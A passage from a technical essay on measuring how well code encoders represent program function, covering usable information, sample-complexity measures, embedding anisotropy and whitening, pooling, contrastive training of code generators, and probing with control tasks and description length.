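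### Usable information

A measure of ease has to specify who is doing the extracting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by fixing a set V of permitted readouts, which they call a predictive family. Each readout f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the average loss of its best member:

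H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the readout gets no input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families it can be much less.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Suppose half the messages order an attack and half a retreat, so that H_V(Y) is 1 bit, and V is a family of text classifiers whose best member gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every decrypted message. Then H_V(Y | X) is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and the usable information is 0.85 bits. On the encrypted messages, the same classifiers can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is zero. Mutual information is the same in both cases, since a reader with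 unlimited computing power could break the code. Decryption therefore raises usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise mutual information.

An encoder can make information usable to a readout that couldn't extract it before. Suppose the task is to predict whether two random bits, a and b, differ. A readout that turns a weighted sum of a and b into a probability can do no better than predicting 50:50, so the bits hold no usable information about the answer for this family of readouts. If an encoder adds a third number, the product ab, the same family can extract the full 1 bit, because the weighted sum a + b − 2ab is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The product adds no new information, since it is computed from a and b. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) states that a feature "can only make existing information more usable".

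Whether a representation captures a property depends on the choice of V, which the definition makes explicit. Hewitt and colleagues treat this family as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. A linear family, for example, tests whether the property lies along some direction in the vectors. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends different probes for different questions, and warns that success with an unrestricted probe does not show that the network uses the property, or even that it could.

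*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same restriction to training data by measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a data set. The measure is intentionally independent of the task the structure will serve, so it could help in choosing pretraining code, but it does not show whether an encoder captures a particular property.

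### Zero-shot scoring, probing and fine-tuning as families of readouts

The usual tests of a code encoder differ mainly in how many adjustable parameters the readout has. Zero-shot retrieval by cosine similarity has none, and clone detection with a tuned threshold has one. A linear map from 768 dimensions to 768, applied to both embeddings before computing their cosine similarity, has about 590,000. Fine-tuning CodeBERT adjusts about 125 million.

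A richer family can always do at least as well as a poorer one that it contains, provided that training finds its best member. Cosine after a trained linear map includes plain cosine as a special case, because the map can leave the embeddings unchanged. Fine-tuning with a cosine readout also includes it, because the encoder's weights can stay the same. We should therefore expect some gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores for any property that pretraining did not happen to make readable by cosine. The scores that Li and colleagues list for CodeBERT show that cosine can use very little of the information about exercises and that a fine-tuned network can use most of it, but they don't show how much a linear map could use.

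The correspondence is loose, and the families are not strictly nested. Linear probes that predict which exercise a single program was written for do not include cosine similarity, which compares two programs. Fine-tuning may also be unable to reproduce some linear maps, because the encoder's last layer restricts the vectors it can output.

Fine-tuning also changes the input, since it starts from the source text rather than the frozen embeddings used in zero-shot scoring and probing. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta treat a fully trainable network as a predictive family. They estimate usable information by fine-tuning the network twice, once with the real inputs and once with empty ones, and use the result to measure how hard a data set is for that type of network.

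The family consists of every function that the network could compute with some setting of its weights, so it is the same whether the weights start from pretraining or from random numbers. Usable information depends only on the best member of the family, so by definition pretraining does not change it. Pretraining can only change which member training finds with the labels and computing time available. A high fine-tuned score is therefore evidence for adaptability only when considered with the number of labels used and the score of the same network without pretraining.

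Finite data weaken the correspondence further. The theory concerns the best readout for the whole population of programs, but training finds one that fits the sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the complexity of the family of readouts and shrinks with more data, so a richer family can score worse in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four text models for ten passes over a data set. By the tenth pass, their estimates of usable information had fallen to their lowest, though accuracy had dropped only slightly. The probability the models assigned to correct answers had fallen before their predictions became wrong. A ranking measure such as MAP@R could miss that kind of change.

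The theory also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. POJ-104 breaks this assumption because it was deliberately split so that the training and test sets contain different problems. A fine-tuned score on POJ-104 therefore measures something more demanding than usable information, since the readout has to work on problems it wasn't fitted on.

Whether fine-tuning appears to have changed a representation also depends on the family of maps used for the comparison. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared pairs of layers by how well one could be reconstructed from the other, using three kinds of map: rotations and reflections alone, the same with a change of scale, and any linear map plus a constant. Over 12,459 comparisons, similarity rose each time the maps were given more freedom, and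 some layers that looked distant under rotation looked nearly identical under the third kind of map. Similarly, a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder could rank programs very differently by cosine and still be close to linear transformations of each other. The study tested only image classifiers and no Transformers, so this possibility would need to be checked for code encoders.

### A noisy label against raw data

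As Hewitt and colleagues note, usable information measures how well the best readout in a family predicts the property, not how many labels it takes to find that readout. It therefore does not cover adaptability. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show with a constructed example in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that which of two representations is better can depend on the number of labels.

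Each input x is a string of d random bits. A hidden string s, also of length d, selects some of the positions, and the label y is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. One representation is a noisy copy of y that is wrong with probability α. The other is x itself. When d = 20 and α = 0.1, a readout that repeats the noisy label is right 90% of the time, and no amount of training data can improve on that.

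With the raw string, each labelled example gives one equation about s. Twenty independent equations determine s, after which every prediction is right. With fewer than twenty, the examples determine the label only for strings that are sums (mod 2) of strings already seen. Ten independent examples determine the labels of about 0.1% of all strings, so accuracy is barely above 50%. Nineteen determine the labels of half of them, for an accuracy of 75%. Randomly drawn examples are not always independent, but the chance that 30 of them fail to determine s is below 0.1%.

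The noisy label is therefore far better than the raw string with 10 examples and worse with 30. Mutual information is higher for the raw string however many examples there are (1 bit against 0.53), so it would be a poor guide for anyone with 10 labels. The comparison also depends on the readout, because solving the equations takes a suitable algorithm. A linear probe on the raw bits would learn nothing if s picks out two or more positions.

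Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real data. They trained probes on three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the features of a network pretrained on photographs, and the compressed encoding from a network trained to reconstruct the digits. With 60 labelled examples, the compressed encoding had the lowest loss, at 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the photograph features and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936 examples, it had the highest loss, at 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the photograph features and 0.10 for the pixels.

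One proposal is to fix a target loss and measure how hard it is for a probe to reach it. Let L(n) be the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples, and let ε be the target loss. The ε sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. The surplus description length sums the loss above ε, Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), where i is the number of training examples. It adapts an older measure, description length, which sums the whole loss over a data set of fixed size. If the loss after one, two, three and four examples is 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and ε is 0.2, the sample complexity is 4 and the surplus is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1.

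For the digits, with ε = 0.1, the photograph features needed 3,395 examples and the pixels 31,936. The compressed code did not reach the target with all the available data, so its sample complexity is known only to be above 31,936. With just 60 examples, the method returns "more than 60" for all three. This result doesn't rank them, but it avoids placing the compressed code first when none of the three yet solves the task.

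These measures depend on ε instead of the size of the data set. In the parity example, the noisy label is better for a target of 85% accuracy, which it meets immediately, while the raw string is better for a target of 95%, which the noisy label never reaches. Whitney and colleagues treat ε as part of how a task is specified, and it is easier to justify than the number of labels a benchmark happens to contain. They acknowledge that the results still depend on the training procedure.

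Code benchmarks usually report scores for at most two amounts of labelled data. On POJ-104 these are the zero-shot score, with no labels, and the fine-tuned score, with 32,000 labelled programs covering 64 problems. Encoders can rank differently on the two scores. In Li and colleagues' results, BGE-M3 leads UniXcoder by 13 points when both are frozen and trails it by 19 after fine-tuning. BGE-M3's fine-tuned score is doubtful, but it would have to be about 19 points too low to undo the reversal. UniXcoder must overtake BGE-M3 somewhere between no labels and 32,000 labelled programs, but the published scores do not show where, so a team with labelled solutions to five problems cannot use them to decide which encoder to choose.

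Researchers could answer that question with Whitney and colleagues' measures by fine-tuning each encoder on, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 problems and reporting how many it needed to reach a stated MAP@R. Whitney and colleagues' own experiments train probes on fixed representations, but fine-tuning can produce the same kind of curve of performance against amount of training data. A second curve for the same network started from random weights would show how many labels pretraining saves.

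## Why embeddings taken straight from pretraining rank code badly

### No loss compares whole programs

Masked-token and next-token losses score predictions of individual tokens, never the pooled vector. A network trained only on these losses may still rank programs well by cosine similarity, but only as a by-product of learning to predict tokens.

Guo and colleagues also pretrained UniXcoder without its contrastive loss to measure how much a loss on embeddings matters. The table gives zero-shot scores for code-to-code search on CodeNet and fine-tuned scores on POJ-104, all as mean average precision in per cent. The overall zero-shot score averages three same-language and six different-language combinations.

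| Encoder | Zero-shot, overall | Zero-shot, same language | Zero-shot, different languages | POJ-104, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.94 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 82.67 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 9.17 | 16.6 | 5.5 | 85.16 |
| CodeT5-base | 7.81 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 88.65 |
| UniXcoder | 20.45 | 25.1 | 18.1 | 90.52 |
| UniXcoder without contrastive training | 13.73 | 20.2 | 10.5 | 87.83 |
| UniXcoder without comments | 12.81 | 18.4 | 10.0 | 87.05 |

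Without contrastive training, UniXcoder's zero-shot score falls by a third, but its fine-tuned score falls by only 2.69 points. The zero-shot score depends heavily on whether pretraining compared embeddings. Fine-tuning also compares embeddings, using labelled programs, so it can largely make up for the omission. CodeT5-base, which pairs an encoder with a text-generating decoder, fits this account. Its zero-shot score is little more than half that of UniXcoder without contrastive training, but its fine-tuned score is higher.

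The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because the two scores come from different data sets and a score of 90.52 leaves little room for improvement. Without contrastive training, the fine-tuned score's shortfall from 100 grows from 9.48 to 12.17 points, or by 28%. Leaving out comments lowers the zero-shot score even more than leaving out contrastive training does, to 12.81. UniXcoder's pretraining includes writing a function's comment from its code, and comments describe in English what the code does, whatever the programming language.

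CodeT5+, a successor to CodeT5 with contrastive pretraining, gives a second indication. Its encoder produces vectors of 768 numbers, and an extra layer reduces them to 256. Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024), in *Isotropy Matters*, tested both sizes on text-to-code search in the six CodeSearchNet languages. The average MRR was 0.66 with the extra layer and 0.37 without it. They attribute the higher score to the smaller dimension, which they say makes it easier for vectors to spread out evenly. But contrastive training probably acted on the 256-number vectors, so the 768-number vectors may score lower simply because the loss was not applied to them directly.

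### Style and language can outweigh function

Lack of direct training explains why good rankings are not guaranteed, but not why the rankings are so often nearly useless. For rankings to be that bad, some other property must dominate the cosine, as loops and recursion did in the earlier example of sorting and searching. In a milder case, suppose an encoder turns each program into the pair (5s, f), where s is +1 or −1 for one of two coding styles and f is +1 or −1 for one of two functions. Two programs with the same function but different styles have a cosine of (−25 + 1)/26, or about −0.92, while two with the same style but different functions have a cosine of about +0.92.

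Shrinking the first coordinate tenfold gives (0.5s, f). The cosines become (−0.25 + 1)/1.25 = +0.6 for the same function in another style and −0.6 for the other function in the same style, so a search by function now succeeds. The rescaling added no information, since multiplying the first coordinate by ten undoes it.

In real code, "style" covers everything that varies between programs with the same function. *Lost in the Latent Space*, a study of authorship and function in code embeddings (2026), lists naming habits, formatting and how an author divides up code. The programming language is the easiest such property to measure, and every encoder in the CodeNet table above scores lower when the query and candidates are in different languages.

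Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, tried to remove information about the programming language from embeddings without training the encoder. They treat each embedding as the sum of a part that depends on the language and a part that does not. Their most successful method for code-to-code search averages the embeddings for each language, finds the directions in which these averages differ, and deletes those directions from every embedding. This requires a language label for each program but no matching pairs of programs.

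On XLCoST, a collection of programs translated between languages, deleting six of the 768 directions in CodeBERT's first-token embeddings raised its MRR from 47.23 to 73.45 (out of 100). Deleting directions can only remove information, so the 26-point rise came entirely from making the remaining information easier to use with cosine similarity. Translations presumably share names and structure, which would explain why CodeBERT does so much better on XLCoST than on CodeNet.

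Programming language can also dominate the embeddings of stronger encoders. CodeT5+ scored 89.51 when the candidates were all in one language other than the query's. Its score fell to 29.89 when the candidates were in many languages, including the query's, because programs in the query's language outranked the translations. Deleting the language directions raised this only to 41.65, so either the method missed much of the language information or other surface features also interfered. UniXcoder gained nothing from the deletion in code-to-code search. Utpala and colleagues attribute this to its comment-writing task, which had already brought the languages' embeddings together.

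The problem persists in recent commercial embeddings. *GraftyVul* (2026), a study of software vulnerabilities, compared embeddings of raw code with embeddings of written summaries of the same code. Raw code scored higher on clones within one language (0.913 versus 0.855), but summaries scored higher on clones across languages (0.989 versus 0.903). A summary leaves out most of the syntax and names, so its embedding has less to represent besides what the code does.

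### The narrow cone

Embeddings from language models also tend to point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it with the average cosine between the embeddings of randomly paired programs, and with the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. Both are near 1 when the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 and a length ratio of 0.995.

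The fact that embeddings lie in a narrow cone helps explain why one fixed similarity threshold doesn't suit every encoder, but such embeddings can still rank programs well. If all embeddings have 10 as their first coordinate and differ only in the second, then for a query at (10, 1), other programs at (10, 1) still rank above those at (10, −1).

Text-to-code search is more vulnerable. Write each query embedding as m + x and each code embedding as n + y, where m is the average query, n is the average function, and x and y are the individual differences. Their inner product is

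m·n + x·n + m·y + x·y.

Only the last term depends on how well this query fits this function. The first two are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the order. The third, m·y, differs between candidates but is the same for every query. If m is much longer than x, this term can dominate, and then every query produces nearly the same ranking. (Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the candidate's vector, but that too is the same for every query.)

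If every query produces the same ranking, each function is the right answer once, so the right answers take ranks 1 through N and the MRR is exactly H_N/N, the chance level. This could explain why frozen CodeBERT does no better than guessing on text-to-code search even though its vectors contain information about the code. It would also explain why Utpala and colleagues had to remove the English component from the queries to improve text-to-code search, since subtracting m from the queries eliminates the m·y term, while subtracting n from the code eliminates only a term that never affected the order. But their gains were at most about 8 points, so a shared offset can't be the whole problem.

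A broader correction is whitening, which rescales embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. It starts from the covariance matrix of the embeddings, whose eigenvectors U give the directions of variation and whose eigenvalues Λ give the variance along each. Diera and colleagues multiply the embeddings by

W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. This multiplies a direction with variance λ by 1/√(λ + ε). With ε = 0, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 grows a hundredfold, which can swamp the embedding with noise. With ε = 0.01, it grows only about tenfold.

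The table shows the results of testing whitening on text-to-code search, averaged over the six CodeSearchNet languages. IsoScore measures how evenly the original code embeddings spread over the available directions, from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | IsoScore before whitening | MRR before | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, frozen | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.173 |
| Code Llama (7 billion parameters), frozen | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.402 |
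| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.061 | 0.456 | 0.514 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.355 | 0.659 | 0.661 |

Whitening closes about 38% of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned CodeBERT, and brings frozen Code Llama close to fine-tuned CodeBERT. The whitening matrices use no labelled pairs, but the scores are not strictly zero-shot, because Diera and colleagues computed the matrices from the full test sets and report the best ε for each model, which can't be chosen without the correct answers. The choice of ε matters a great deal, since with ε = 0 CodeBERT averages only 0.042 and stays close to zero on Go, Java and PHP.

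The toy case shows when whitening can help. The variances of 5s and f are 25 and 1, so full whitening turns (5s, f) into (s, f), and both cosines become zero. Whitening equalises all directions, whether or not they matter. Suppose function occupies three coordinates, as in (5s, f₁, f₂, f₃). Before whitening, a program with the same function in another style has a cosine of −0.79, and one with the same style but opposite values in all three function coordinates has +0.79. After whitening, the cosines are +0.5 and −0.5. Whitening therefore works if a few high-variance directions carry irrelevant properties and many lower-variance ones carry function. The large gains for Code Llama suggest that its embeddings are arranged somewhat like this.

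The fine-tuned CodeBERT is evidence that the cone is not the only cause of poor ranking. Its IsoScore is still only 0.061, yet its MRR is more than 200 times that of the frozen encoder. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) found a similar pattern in text models. Fine-tuning did not necessarily spread the vectors more evenly, and the number of elongated directions grew, but those directions now encoded the essential linguistic knowledge. The information in the elongated directions seems to matter more than their length. This may also be why whitening generally failed to help fine-tuned text models in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024).

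### Which vectors to pool

Pooling determines which token vectors contribute to the embeddings being compared. In *How to get better embeddings with code pre-trained models?*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared the vector of a special token with the mean of all code-token vectors. They trained a small classifier on the embeddings instead of using cosine similarity, so their results concern what a trained classifier can recover from them.

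On BigCloneBench, the two left-to-right generators gained the most. Replacing the last token with the mean raised the F1 score from 0.346 to 0.778 for CodeGen and from 0.355 to 0.730 for CodeGPT. The score for CodeBERT, whose special token comes first, rose only from 0.403 to 0.427. In 27 comparisons across three tasks, the mean was significantly better for CodeBERT in nine and significantly worse in four.

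The last token's vector makes a weak embedding, even though it is the only one in a left-to-right network that can draw on the whole program. Pretraining uses that vector to predict the next token. After the closing line of a function, the next token is often a line break or the start of something unrelated, and predicting it takes little knowledge of what the function did. The mean of all the token vectors includes those from the middle of the program, where the next token depends more on the program's purpose.

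CodeBERT's special first token has a related weakness. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found that BERT, a text encoder, gives most of its attention in code to identifiers (the names of variables and functions) and very little to the special first token. Using the identifiers' vectors instead of that token's raised CodeBERT's F1 score in clone detection by 21 to 24%.

Embedding quality also depends on the layer the embedding is taken from, though the evidence comes from natural-language text. *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer* (2022) reports that the quality of first-token embeddings varied dramatically between layers, while that of mean-pooled embeddings varied little. Most tests of frozen code encoders use only the last layer, the one closest to predicting tokens.

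Such choices may explain some large disagreements between frozen scores. On POJ-104, Li, Chen and colleagues list CodeBERT at 2.55 and UniXcoder at 29.9. *Towards Better Code Understanding in Decoder-Only Models with Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives 20.38 and 42.08. After fine-tuning, the two papers' scores differ by only about one point. The papers may pool differently. They may also use different metrics, since Lin and colleagues report mean average precision without mentioning a cut-off at R. Over the full ranking, chance would be about 4.2% instead of 0.23%, so 20.38 would be about five times chance. In either case, CodeBERT's 2.55 reflects the test set-up as well as the encoder.

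### Code generators as encoders

Code generators were trained on far more code than CodeBERT. In *Are Decoder-Only Large Language Models the Silver Bullet for Code Search?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes them better encoders, using eleven left-to-right models, nearly all with about 7 billion parameters. They put an instruction before each query, averaged the token vectors of the last layer and ranked code by cosine similarity.

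Frozen, the models had an average MRR between 0.085 and 0.313 on CodeSearchNet. The best was Qwen2.5-Coder. All of them beat CodeBERT, which scored 0.030 in this test, but none was good enough for practical search. (UniXcoder's 0.706 in the same table is not a fair comparison, because Chen and colleagues describe that model as already fine-tuned on pairs of text and code. Lin and colleagues found 0.464 for it without fine-tuning.)

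Chen and colleagues then changed the attention mask so that each token could draw on the whole input, trained the models briefly to restore masked tokens, and trained them contrastively on CodeSearchNet. The contrastive stage took 1,000 steps of 64 examples and updated only small added matrices, leaving the original weights unchanged. Afterwards, the models' average MRRs ranged from 0.545 to 0.740. CodeGemma's rose from 0.114 to 0.740.

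On CoSQA+, a set of web search queries matched with Python code, CodeGemma's average cosine similarity between query and code was originally only 0.012 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Training on CodeSearchNet increased this difference to 0.201, although the training data did not include CoSQA+.

Most of the improvement on CodeSearchNet did not require code-search data. When Chen and colleagues repeated the contrastive training with E5, a general text-retrieval collection, CodeGemma reached 0.689, achieving 92% of the gain it got from training on CodeSearchNet itself. The figures for Llama 3 and Mistral, two general language models, were 94% and 96%. E5 is not always an adequate substitute, though. On CoSQA+, CodeGemma's mean average precision was 0.043 with E5 training, against 0.242 with code-search data.

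A loss on the pooled vector is not enough unless it pulls together items that share a meaning but are worded differently. When Chen and colleagues instead paired two randomly perturbed passes over the same Wikipedia sentence, Llama 3 and Mistral improved only to 0.391 and 0.257, and CodeGemma fell to 0.077.

Lin and colleagues tested CL4D, a similar method that keeps the left-to-right restriction. They paired functions in six languages with the first line of their documentation. For each query they added a hard negative, a function with a different meaning that UniXcoder placed nearby. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after this training, without fine-tuning on either test. It also gives POJ-104 scores after fine-tuning.

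| Generator | Parameters | CodeSearchNet, before → after | POJ-104, before → after | POJ-104, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 125 million | 0.12 → 67.56 | 9.41 → 25.93 | 87.96 |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 1.42 → 71.97 | 13.20 → 45.84 | 89.68 |
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 0.07 → 74.18 | 15.57 → 71.14 | 83.98 |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 6.66 → 73.21 | 27.62 → 69.99 | 92.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 0.12 → 76.02 | 16.51 → 71.18 | 89.71 |

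These results suggest that left-to-right attention is not the main obstacle, since DeepSeek-Coder kept it and its score still rose from 0.12 to 76.02. The CodeSearchNet scores are zero-shot in name only, because CL4D trains on functions paired with their documentation.

POJ-104 is more informative because its programs are in C and C++, which were not among the six languages, and the contrastive stage never paired two programs. The three largest models still rose to about 70, but CodeGPT, the smallest, gained much less. SantaCoder led CodeGPT by 45 points before fine-tuning but scored lower afterward, so the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores again rank the encoders differently.

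Contrastive training also makes the choice of pooling method matter less. Lin and colleagues compared mean and last-token pooling for CodeGen, with padding either before or after the text. After training, the four combinations scored between 67.10 and 71.98 on CodeSearchNet. Last-token pooling with padding before the text scored highest, and mean pooling with padding after the text was close behind at 71.42.

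### The embedding models of 2025 and 2026

Developers have since made this extra stage routine. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the usual procedure for code generators as pooling their vectors and then refining the result through contrastive training on pairs such as questions and answers or equivalent functions. The finished model outputs an embedding instead of more code.

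Jina AI built its two code-embedding models this way from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The models use the last token's vector, which worked better than the mean of the token vectors in Jina AI's trials. Zhao and colleagues found that the mean worked better for generators without contrastive training, but that training changes what the last vector represents. *Text2Token* (2025) likewise found that the best pooling rule for text models depends on how they were trained, with last-token pooling working better for its own method and mean pooling for an earlier one.

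Jina's models also take a short instruction naming the task, such as finding equivalent code or finding a relevant comment. The same program can therefore have different embeddings for different tasks. This partly solves the problem in the toy case, because the right size for the style coordinate depends on what the user wants to find.

*CORE-Bench* (2026), a code-retrieval benchmark, tests models with several other designs. C2LLM-7B uses attention to learn how to combine the token vectors, rather than following a fixed rule. CodeRankEmbed is also trained contrastively on matched queries and code but has only 137 million parameters, so a large generator is only one of several possible starting points.

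The choice of pairs remains a weak point in contrastive pre-training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Soft-Labeled Contrastive Pre-training for Function-level Code Representation*, warn that automatically altered copies of a program often look very similar to the original. A network can match such pairs by their surface structure and learn little about function. Li and colleagues instead paired code with comments and parts of the syntax tree.

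A more even spread of embeddings is not a reliable sign of success either. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of isotropy, or evenness of spread, may vary with the task, and that recent text-embedding models vary their isotropy through their instructions.

### Writing a program and embedding it

A model that can write a sorting function may be unable to recognise another one by cosine similarity, because the two tasks use the network differently. When a model writes code, each new token can draw on the vectors of all earlier tokens, in every layer. The model only has to get the next token right, so it never has to summarise the whole program in one vector, as a cosine comparison between programs requires.

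Next-token training rewards emphasising surface details in the last layer. The same sorting algorithm needs different tokens in Python and C at almost every step. The programming language, indentation and names affect nearly all predictions, while the program's overall purpose affects only some. An average of the last layer's vectors may therefore mostly reflect surface details, which a search for code by function should ignore.

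Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether training on code improves frozen embeddings. Their models include four general language models and a code-focused counterpart of each. The table gives average MRR on CodeSearchNet, with the general model first in each pair.

| General model and code model | Frozen | After contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CodeGemma | 0.222, 0.114 | 0.725, 0.740 |
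| Mistral, CodeMistral | 0.104, 0.085 | 0.692, 0.706 |
| Llama 2, CodeLlama | 0.098, 0.110 | 0.545, 0.718 |
| DeepSeekLLM, DeepSeekCoder | 0.114, 0.147 | 0.719, 0.724 |

The code model scores higher after fine-tuning in all four pairs, but when frozen it scores higher in only two. The clearest case is CodeGemma, which is Gemma with further training on mathematics and generated code. Its frozen score is about half of Gemma's. The differences after fine-tuning are small except between Llama 2 and CodeLlama. The printed averages differ from the plain means of the six language scores by up to about 0.03, but the plain means show the same pattern. The results fit the view that training on code can add something useful for search while making it harder to use through cosine similarity.

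A low frozen score is therefore weak evidence that a generator doesn't represent what programs do. The success of a short contrastive stage is better evidence that it does, especially when the stage uses general text or other programming languages. It is not proof, because contrastive training changes the network's output and could create some of the missing structure. Lin and colleagues' results show that the starting network matters, since the same recipe gave CodeGPT a score of 25.93 on POJ-104 and SantaCoder 71.14. But SantaCoder is about nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size.

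## What small classifiers recover from a frozen encoder

### Training a probe

Contrastive training changes an encoder's weights, so a good ranking afterwards does not show how much of the structure was already there. A probe keeps the weights fixed. The researcher runs a few thousand programs through the frozen encoder, stores the vectors and pairs each with a label, such as the algorithm the program uses. A linear probe turns a vector h into a probability for each label by computing softmax(Ah + b). Training adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b, and the researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on vectors outside its training set. With 768-dimensional vectors and 20 possible labels, A and b contain 15,380 parameters in total, compared with about 125 million in CodeBERT.

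Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the vector through one or more layers of hidden units before predicting the property. An MLP can recover properties that no linear probe can, such as whether two bits differ, but its greater capacity also makes it more able to learn to compute the property instead of extracting it from the vector.

The main objection to probing is that high accuracy may show only that the probe has learned the task, not that the representation encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise this issue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If an encoder gives every input a different vector, a flexible enough probe with enough labels can learn any task from those vectors.

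### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang's answer is to give the same probe a second task that only the probe can learn. Their example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and keep it fixed. If "run" draws "adjective", then every "run" in the data counts as an adjective, whatever the sentence. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then define

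selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, an older text encoder.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Its score of 97.3 on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe does nearly as well on tags unrelated to language. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

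A second check is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the layers that add context with untrained ones. A linear probe for parts of speech still scored 96.3%, against 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's first and second trained layers. By accuracy alone, training those layers made almost no difference. Selectivity separates them better, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network makes words easy to identify, which helps greatly in guessing parts of speech, and that probes on the second trained layer must rely more on something else.

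Control tasks rest on the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends on the probe and not the encoder. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a text generator, by resetting all its weights to random values. Accuracy on random tags fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for an MLP probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe, when it should have stayed the same if the assumption held. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the encoder keeps words easy to identify rather than that the probe is too flexible.

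Selectivity and the untrained-network check can disagree. Li and colleagues also tried a method without a separate classifier. They trained a short series of vectors to place before the input and took the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80. Yet when GPT-2's weights were random, it tagged only 13.14% of words correctly, barely more than the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.89%. The untrained network seems the better check, because it removes the pretraining whose effect is in question. But the result depends on which weights the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept its trained word vectors, and its accuracy stayed above 96%.

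### Counting the effort

Accuracy also doesn't show how difficult it was for the probe to learn the labels from the vectors. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty by using the probe to compress the labels. A sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the trained probe, sending label yᵢ for vector xᵢ takes −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to that label, so confident correct predictions take few bits. But the receiver starts without the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to supply it.

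Their "online code" includes that cost indirectly. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left. With S − 1 blocks after the first, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of the next block | its vectors),

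where the sum runs over i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 100 programs with two possible labels, sent in blocks of 10, 40 and 50. The first block costs 10 bits. With one encoder, the probe needs only those 10 labels to give every later label a probability of 0.9, so the other 90 cost 13.7 bits and the total is 23.7. With another encoder, the probe manages only 0.6 on the second block and reaches 0.9 on the third. The total is then 10 + 29.5 + 7.6 = 47.1 bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the second took twice as many bits because it needed more labels to get there. (This is the measure that Whitney and colleagues adapted.)

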